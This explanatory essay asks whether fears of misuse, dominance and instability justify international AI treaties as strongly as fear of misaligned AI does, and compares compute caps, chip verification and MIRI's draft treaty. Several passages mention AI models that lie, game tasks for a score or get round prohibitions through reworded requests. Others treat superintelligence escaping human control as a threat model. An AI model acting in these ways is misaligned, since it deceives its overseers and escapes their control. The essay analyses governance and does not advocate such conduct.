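# Do misuse, dominance and stability justify the same AI treaty as fear of misaligned AI?

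## What an AI treaty can restrict, and the reasons given for one

In an international AI treaty, states accept limits on how they and the companies on their territory build, trade or use artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several. The best-known argument for one starts from the fear that advanced AI will escape human control. But a person can reject that fear, or trust engineers to deal with the problem in time, and still want a treaty. Which international limits would remain justified if every AI system did what its operators told it?

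Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers or users intend. Alignment pessimism is the view that researchers will probably not solve this problem before AI becomes powerful enough to take control from people. This definition of alignment is deliberately narrow and doesn't require the intentions to be good, so an aligned system would help a user who wanted to poison someone. Some writers use the word more broadly, for AI that acts in the interest of humanity as a whole. One reason to avoid that usage is that it rules out most of the dangers described below by definition.

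Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that humanity's future with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, depends on more than alignment. Many people who expect such AI disagree, because they think humanity will permanently lose power if alignment fails and can use aligned AI to solve its remaining problems if alignment succeeds. The paper replies that some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before then. The second point seems stronger, because a state that already has a commanding lead has little reason to sign it away, however good its AI's advice.

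### Three reasons that do not depend on losing control

An alignment-independent rationale is a reason for international AI rules that would hold even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. The three that matter for treaties are concerns about misuse, dominance and stability.

The misuse rationale is the concern that people will use obedient AI for mass harm. It centres on a single individual, with no organisation behind them, who uses a model to engineer a dangerous pathogen or to attack power grids and hospital networks. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) argues that it hardly matters where this individual lives. Pathogens and cyberattacks cross borders, so the country with the laxest rules sets the level of risk for the others.

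The dominance rationale is the concern that one state, firm or small group will use obedient AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. For example, a company might build AI that does research as well as its own scientists, use it to develop better chips and then weapons, and after a few years be too powerful for any government to make it obey a law. This scenario does not require any AI system to disobey anyone. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that if trends continued until AI matched the world's human research effort, AI research effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 percent for human research effort. The 25-fold figure is a tenfold gain from more efficient models multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain from additional chips. The estimate extrapolates trends that may not last.

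The stability rationale is the concern that AI will make war or dangerous crises between states more likely. According to an essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, the racers believe that the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and that the runner-up could face annihilation if war broke out. If the runner-up learns that its rival is six months from such a lead, bombing the rival's data centres this month may look safer than waiting. Faster events could also make crises more dangerous. Forethought imagines the past century's events running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

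The same race can raise concerns about both dominance and stability, but the feared harms differ. The dominance concern is that somebody wins, while the stability concern is about what the others do to stop them or what happens by accident along the way.

### Why people want slower AI

Americans who want slower AI often have concerns other than rogue machines. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent of US adults thought so in late September, while only 8 percent thought development was too slow. The share who thought it too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. Pew Research Center had already found 63 percent in February, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), so the autumn's warnings about rogue AI agents did not create this opinion.

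The most useful question for separating the reasons comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked which worried them more, 52 percent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Even if every one of those 33 percent also thought AI was moving too fast, they would make up only about half of the 64 percent. (The two figures come from different samples, so the sum is rough.)

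Loss of control also worries a majority. In the same poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people. People hold several fears at once. An October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), found that 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems and 65 percent feared significant job losses.

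*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the US government to prioritise human control of AI, and about as many want it to protect workers. It quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose chief concern is a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. He would lose his job even to perfectly obedient AI, so his concern doesn't depend on misalignment. But governments can address unemployment with domestic policy, so job loss is a weaker reason for a treaty than a danger that starts abroad.

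The polls also provide little evidence about views on treaties. When Quinnipiac University asked what AI companies in the United States should do, 30 percent of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow development down. A respondent could want either and still oppose any agreement with China.

### Compute, chips and models

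Most treaty proposals work through hardware. Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output is good. A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computing for each answer, but the total is large when millions of people use it. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

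The usual yardstick for AI chips is Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Drafters like to control AI through chips because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Algorithms and trained models have no such bottleneck. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and no authority can recall the copies once they are in circulation.

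A limit fixed in FLOP also permits more capable systems every year unless somebody lowers it. According to Forethought, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Developers get still more capability from the same compute through improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and the use of software tools.

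### The instruments

A compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use to train one AI system, or how much one actor may hold. It is one kind of development limit, which is any rule on what people may build or research. Other kinds include bans on certain research and speed limits, which restrict how fast capability may grow but not the level it may eventually reach.

Use-based rules govern what people may do with an AI system, whatever its size, and don't restrict its development. The clearest international example is the November 2024 understanding between the United States and China that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes building on it with an official dialogue about military uses of AI.

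An export control restricts the sale of chips, equipment or models abroad. Much of its appeal is that it needs no agreement from the receiving country, but it does not restrain the exporter. US controls have left Chinese researchers with far less computing power, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes those researchers as incredibly inventive.

Access-sharing works in the opposite direction, by giving other states or the public a share of AI systems, compute or the benefits from them. Forethought suggests spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. But anything a treaty shares to prevent dominance may also become available to someone who wants to misuse it.

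### Where treaty designs differ

Proposals for international cooperation on AI differ in whether they would restrict what companies may build. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasts two views of the current US-China talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects no arms control and proposes a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines, which would not restrict what companies may build.

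A treaty that limits development needs a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which prohibit training runs above a specified amount of compute. The people proposing these limits broadly agree about the danger, but the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵, while Andrea Miotti and colleagues and, separately, Anthony Aguirre chose 10²⁷.

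Treaties can differ in who may still proceed. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals have a second, lower threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer needs a licence; the MIRI draft requires monitoring from 10²² FLOP. A treaty could also exempt existing leaders and stop only newcomers, as nonproliferation agreements do. That might suit someone worried about terrorists, but anyone worried about dominance would see the leaders' exemption as the problem itself.

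Which states need to join a treaty depends on what it restricts. A rule about nuclear launch decisions needs the nuclear powers. A compute cap needs the states with the largest data centres, and would be far easier to enforce if the chipmaking states also joined. Each member will want to know whether the others are complying. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, since China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which even a deal that benefits both sides fails if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it.

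Verification is the answer to that dilemma, and Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure known chips do nothing forbidden, track new chips from the factory onwards, and find hidden chips. Tools for known chips include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. As a last resort, inspectors can have a site's power cut. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds inspectors who work alongside staff and question them, as inspectors do in nuclear power plants and banks. Tracking new chips is manageable because few factories make them.

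The main weakness of a treaty limiting AI chips is that they can be hidden. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One satellite-image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as hotels and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

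If training uses 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, while 10,000 H100s need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. A strict cap is therefore much harder to police than a loose one, yet falling compute requirements give drafters a reason to choose strict caps.

Treaties also differ in how long they last. An exit condition states what must be true before the limits relax or end, and it depends heavily on the reason for the limits. Proof that researchers can align powerful systems would remove the alignment pessimist's case for a cap, but it would not reassure a state that fears a rival's army of aligned AI systems.

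### When a reason supports a clause

A rule on AI can restrict development or use, and it can be national or internationally binding. These two choices are independent, though the debate often bundles them together. China requires companies to register and test models under national law, and the Carnegie Endowment judges that China's regulations did not dramatically slow innovation. A single state could also forbid large training runs at home. Internationally, states can agree on a narrow rule about nuclear launches or on a worldwide cap. Showing that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that the remedy must restrict development or that it must be a treaty.

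A danger is a reason for a treaty clause only if the clause reduces that danger, and does so better than a less restrictive measure would. The comparison has to include the clause's drawbacks, because almost any danger from AI would shrink if nobody built AI. The less restrictive measure must also be one that could work, so an unenforceable rule on how AI is used doesn't count against an enforceable cap.

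A rule requiring humans to make nuclear launch decisions directly addresses the fear that an AI system will set off a launch. A cap on training compute would be far more burdensome and would barely address it, since a military could connect a small, old model to its launch system. This part of the stability rationale therefore supports a rule on use and gives almost no support to a cap. But the stability rationale also includes the fear that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, which a rule on launch decisions does not reduce. Arguments from alignment pessimism should also be judged by whether a less burdensome rule would address the fear. They have a stronger initial case for caps, because a rule on use assumes that the user controls the system.

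## The treaty that follows from believing alignment is hard

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the most detailed draft treaty for people who think alignment is hard, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, with commentary and historical precedents. The team calls the numbers in it best guesses and expects negotiators to revise them.

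### Why nobody may build it

Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research run from 2028 to 2033. From that point each generation of AI could help build the next, and superintelligence might follow within months or a few years. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) separates the claim that capability keeps rising with more compute and data from the claim that no barrier stops current techniques short of superintelligence. A sceptic can accept the first claim and still expect such a barrier. But the argument is that if superintelligence might arrive within ten years, and an inspection system takes years to build, governments can't wait for proof before they start building one.

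The next premise is that alignment will not be ready. A model's behaviour comes from billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can reliably work out from them why the model made a choice, or write a goal into them by hand. Scher and colleagues point to failures that developers have not fixed. Users can still get round a model's prohibitions by rewording their requests, and models sometimes lie or find ways to score well on a task without doing it. Harder versions of these problems would appear in systems too powerful to correct afterwards.

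This evidence shows that current methods are imperfect, but not how fast they will improve. The team does not try to defend the premise fully, and argues that a treaty needs only the weaker claim that success is far from guaranteed. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Those respondents may have been counting disasters caused by obedient AI, so the result is a better measure of general alarm than of pessimism about alignment.

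Pessimists also hold that a superintelligence that escaped control in one country would threaten all the others. If so, a halt by the careful states alone would achieve little. The team estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

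Finally, nobody can predict a dangerous capability before training. Developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it, and by then it may be too late to go back, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and no developer can prove to a rival state that it has deleted them all.

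Together these premises lead to a ban on development that applies to everyone and leaves a wide margin for error. If AI were obedient, only the premise that alignment is hard would be false, since obedient systems might also arrive soon, surprise their developers and endanger people across borders. Pessimism about alignment adds a reason to stop the most responsible developer as well as the most reckless, because neither could control the result.

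### Limits on training

Under MIRI's draft, every member state bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing, at the site. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

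The ban would stop developers from repeating training runs they had already done by 2025, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues compare the cap to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but inspectors can measure compute in advance and can't measure capability in advance. The cap therefore rests on the premise that capability is unpredictable. Its strictness rests on the same premise, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect danger.

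Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, has a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. People could keep using their copies, but law-abiding developers could not make large changes to them.

A developer's purpose makes little difference under the draft treaty. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and members must assume that any unauthorised run above the limits aims to create it. A firm that exceeded the limits without authorisation to build a better translation system would break the same rule as one that did so to build a weapon. The technical body may make exceptions for activities it judges safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. But the draft exempts no army,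 government or laboratory for being trustworthy, which makes sense if good intentions don't help anyone control a superintelligence.

### Chips and research

Enforcing a limit on training requires knowing where the chips are. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, move it to a declared facility or declare the one it is in, and submit a register of its chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The rule would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but it could affect university laboratories. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded one.

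The number 16 follows from the training thresholds. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. (The estimates in the previous section are slower because they assume a more precise format.) Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do training that requires approval without getting it, but would need years to break the outright ban.

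The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. An appendix to the same report has a slower schedule, in which authorities register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, and then take up to two years to register the smallest. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten doubted that satellites could pick out a site with 1,000 chips, and a site with 17 would be far harder to find. This treaty can tolerate fewer missing clusters than one meant only to slow the field down, because it rests on the premise that a single failure would harm everyone.

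If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap total annual production so that no member could stockpile chips before leaving the treaty. Inside data centres, inspectors could limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training requires much faster connections than running a finished model. If they could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

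Better algorithms could defeat these measures, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal. The team says that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but fears a sudden advance that would leave inspectors no time to react. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

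To enforce these restrictions, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The team estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable. It concedes that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers could be hard to detect. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. This part of the treaty would therefore work best if states adopted it before AI could automate much of the research.

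### Members, outsiders and existing models

The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council and decide everything by consensus, while other countries could join the agreement without a seat on the council. Both would give up the race to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. Few governments would accept that loss if they thought the leading country could use superintelligence safely. A government that trusted its own engineers to keep the technology safe would have reason to prefer a treaty that stopped only its rivals.

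A member that suspects a secret site can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, and the host must then grant access within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus and has only two member countries, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft has both countries run independent verification with their own intelligence services and offers asylum to whistleblowers. A veto would presumably also raise suspicion, but that is less informative than an inspection.

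Members would not ordinarily sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that this would leave those countries with ageing hardware, while members could encourage them to join by offering access to supervised computing and technical help. It also suggests that members ban imports of outsiders' AI services. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. These "Protective Actions" could also target members, and other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

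A state leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face a strike afterwards. These harsh terms also depend on the premise that one failure anywhere harms everyone. If superintelligence threatened only the country that built it, other countries would have little justification for bombing a data centre.

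People could keep using existing AI, which would make the treaty less of a burden. This permission rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. AI has improved a great deal since, so a government adopting the draft now would have to review that judgement before letting the newest models keep running. According to Barnett, once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, inspectors must monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which may be prohibitively difficult. The longer states wait, the less AI they may be able to keep under such a treaty.

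### Two related drafts

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same compute thresholds as MIRI's agreement. The two differ mainly in who decides and which research remains legal. A majority of the draft's 15-member council could order a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. A developer could also start a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the treaty's agency failed to respond within 30 days, whereas MIRI's version requires explicit approval.

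The idea of a treaty built around a compute cap is older. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning civilian and military AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the month before, recommended the same figure and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti expected states to lower the cap as algorithms improved, but the later proposal by Miotti and colleagues raised it to 10²⁷.

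| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Oversight from | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Chips to declare | Clusters above 16 H100s | Clusters above 16 H100s | "Large concentrations" |
| Decisions | US and China, by consensus | 15 states, mostly by majority | Agency still to be negotiated |
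| Restricted research | Work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Any gain in frontier methods, and all AI beyond machine learning | No separate restriction |
| Existing models above the cap | Use continues | Use continues | Possession and use banned |

Miotti also differs from the MIRI team on who may study dangerous systems. His treaty would create an international agency to research highly powerful AI and learn how to control it. This is hard to reconcile with the pessimist's premises. If nobody knows how to control such a system, the agency doesn't either, and its good governance would not help after a failure. The agency could study weaker systems safely, but then it would hardly need an exemption from the treaty's limits. MIRI's version includes a jointly monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the limits.

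Miotti's preamble lists human misuse as well as uncontrolled AI among the dangers, while MIRI's is about extinction from superintelligence. But both proposals set the same cap, so the stated reason for a treaty does not determine how strict it will be.

### Disputes over the premises

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, answers the common objection that some state will cheat by arguing that a state which understood the danger would have no incentive to. Leaders sometimes risk war, but they do not seek their own destruction, and even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. The page concedes that a reckless state might proceed if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think those odds are far too optimistic and that building superintelligence would be suicide.

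How well this reply works depends on how likely leaders think extinction is. Suppose a leader values winning at 1 and staying out of the race at 0. A 5 percent risk of extinction is then worth taking unless extinction is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. At 10 percent the threshold falls to 9 times, and at 50 percent to 1. Scher and colleagues tell governments that a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to sign. That seems right, but a leader who cared mainly about the regime's survival over the next few years might still take the risk and cheat.

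A state deciding whether to pause also has to consider its rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose to race or pause, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. When both consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they fear it less, they may both prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat, or they may race, especially if neither is ahead. In some cases the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake. So fear of catastrophe can remove the motive to defect, but the state that is behind has to share that fear. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present but improving as concern about AI rises.

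If Anyone Builds It relies on deterrence to restrain a leader who remains unpersuaded. Few governments would want to test an alliance of major powers that had promised to use force. This is a reasonable answer for a small state with few chips, but a much weaker one if the defector is the United States or China, since the treaty depends on those two to enforce it.

Even a pause that everyone respects may become fragile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that is six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower would need 12 months to catch up, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader, and deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Compute keeps growing during a pause unless the treaty prevents it. MIRI's draft would let the Council limit chip production, but the United States and China would both have to agree each time. The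 model's result is a good reason to write a production limit into the treaty from the start.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. MIRI's answer is the research limits, which would have to hold until alignment is solved. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement could fail before then, but they think a delay would still be worthwhile because researchers could use the time to work on alignment.

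Others expect that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. The team replies that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. Somebody would have to align or contain the AI systems doing the research before trusting their results. This makes the plan a gamble, though it could still work, and the team accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. It wants a treaty that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment research will take.

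A government might accept all this and still prefer to wait for clearer evidence of danger. Barnett answers that no reliable warning would come before the point of no return, and that with every year of delay there will be more chips in more places. He recommends steps short of a halt: tracking AI chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few countries, developing ways to monitor their use and requiring companies to report what their models can do. A government could take these steps without believing that alignment will fail, and it would need much the same monitoring system if it later decided only to slow AI down or steer it.

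## Misuse: whether development limits keep dangerous capabilities from attackers

Someone who trusts developers to keep AI under control may still worry that customers will misuse it. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI system to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people before they feel ill. One real doomsday cult, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the sect's attacks killed dozens, far fewer than it wanted. Nielsen worries that AI could give apocalyptic groups the competence they have usually lacked.

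Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes how fear of misuse leads people to demand strict control. AI is getting better at coding and science, and at some point it could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen. Some people will try, society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single success might kill thousands or millions. People usually conclude that only a strict regime to keep such models from spreading can manage the danger. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts the premises but rejects that conclusion.

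Because pathogens cross borders, it is fairly easy to argue that such a regime should be international. Showing that the regime must include a compute cap is much harder, because an attacker needs access to a dangerous model, and some ways of denying access still allow developers to train one.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's objection depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most capable systems at any given time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing has a frontier target and need only watch the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The best model costs more to train every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it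 again falls quickly. A government with a fixed-capability target therefore has more people to watch each year.

To prevent misuse, governments mostly need to keep attackers from reaching fixed levels of capability. If an AI model helped cause a smallpox outbreak, the outbreak would be just as deadly even if much better models had since appeared.

Toner compares the problem to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by guarding enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear weapons never became that easy to make, so the success of nuclear treaties is weak evidence that a similar treaty would keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

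Hacking fits the pattern less well. A defender with this year's model may find and fix the flaws that an attacker could exploit with last year's, so the attacker's ability relative to the defender's matters too. Toner thinks this kind of defense works to some extent in some cases.

Toner makes this argument about misuse and does not extend it to AI that escapes control. Superintelligence is arguably also a fixed level of ability, and it would also get cheaper to build, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as compute. But the pessimist's immediate concern is the first developer to build it, who will probably need one of the world's largest data centres. A terrorist, by contrast, can wait for someone else to build a model and then download it.

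### How long a compute cap would hold

Suppose the first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training, and a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, as MIRI's draft does. Nobody could lawfully train such a model until the compute it needs had fallen a hundredfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log(100) ÷ log(*r*) years, or about 4.2 years at the threefold annual fall that Forethought reported. The table also shows when the requirement would reach 10²² FLOP, below which training needs no permission under MIRI's draft.

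| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 | 4 |
| Threefold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 1.3-fold | 17.5 | 35 |

The tenfold and 1.3-fold rates are hypothetical. Requirements might fall tenfold a year if AI systems took over much of the research, and 1.3-fold a year if a treaty's restrictions on research worked well. A long-lasting cap would therefore get most of its protection from the research restrictions, which are also the hardest part to enforce.

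Even after 10²⁴ FLOP became enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors could refuse to approve a run, or halt it when the model showed dangerous abilities, until the requirement fell below 10²² FLOP. Drafters could also lower the cap as methods improved. To keep pace with a threefold annual fall in the compute required, they would have to lower it to 10²² FLOP within 4.2 years. The ban would then cover training that 16 H100s can finish in about a week, so inspectors would have to look for very small clusters.

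Secret training sites matter less for misuse than they do to a pessimist about alignment, at least at first, because a hostile government could afford one but a lone attacker could not. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and the chips alone would cost around $300 million at 2025 prices.

A bigger weakness is that developers can improve a model without another large training run. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 used the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. A treaty that counted only the main training run would have missed those gains. MIRI's draft does limit post-training of models above the cap to 10²³ FLOP, but 16 H100s could do that much in about ten weeks, and their owner would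 not have to declare them. Whether that would be enough to add a dangerous skill presumably depends on how close the model already was to having it.

### How quickly attackers catch up

Attackers can often download a model that already exists, but the calculation above assumes they have to wait for somebody to train a new one within the cap. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer, because society can use that time to prepare. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of the buffer's length.

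In general ability, the best open-weight model is now about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models at those levels earlier, so the lag behind the best private models could be longer.

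Open-weight models' lag behind closed models is longer in hacking too. In October 2026, Barry compared models on an index of cyber ability for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested two older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the results don't show that the lag has started growing again.

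Estimates of how far open models lag can differ by several months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. If developers tune their models to questions they can see, the shorter figures understate the lag of open-weight models. But even ten months is far less than the 4.2 years in the example. Toner wrote that it often takes only a couple of years before an ability that once needed a world-class cluster can run on a gaming chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that this takes a year or less.

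In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, which created a buffer before attackers could get similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The buffer ended within five months, when GLM-5.3 was released with similar abilities and anyone could download it.

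Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox security fixes before the updates reach users. Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to identify the flaws they repaired and build attacks on browsers that had not yet been updated. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of compute for each. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal passwords. A compute cap adopted the next day would not have protected anyone from such attacks, since attackers could already have had a copy of the model.

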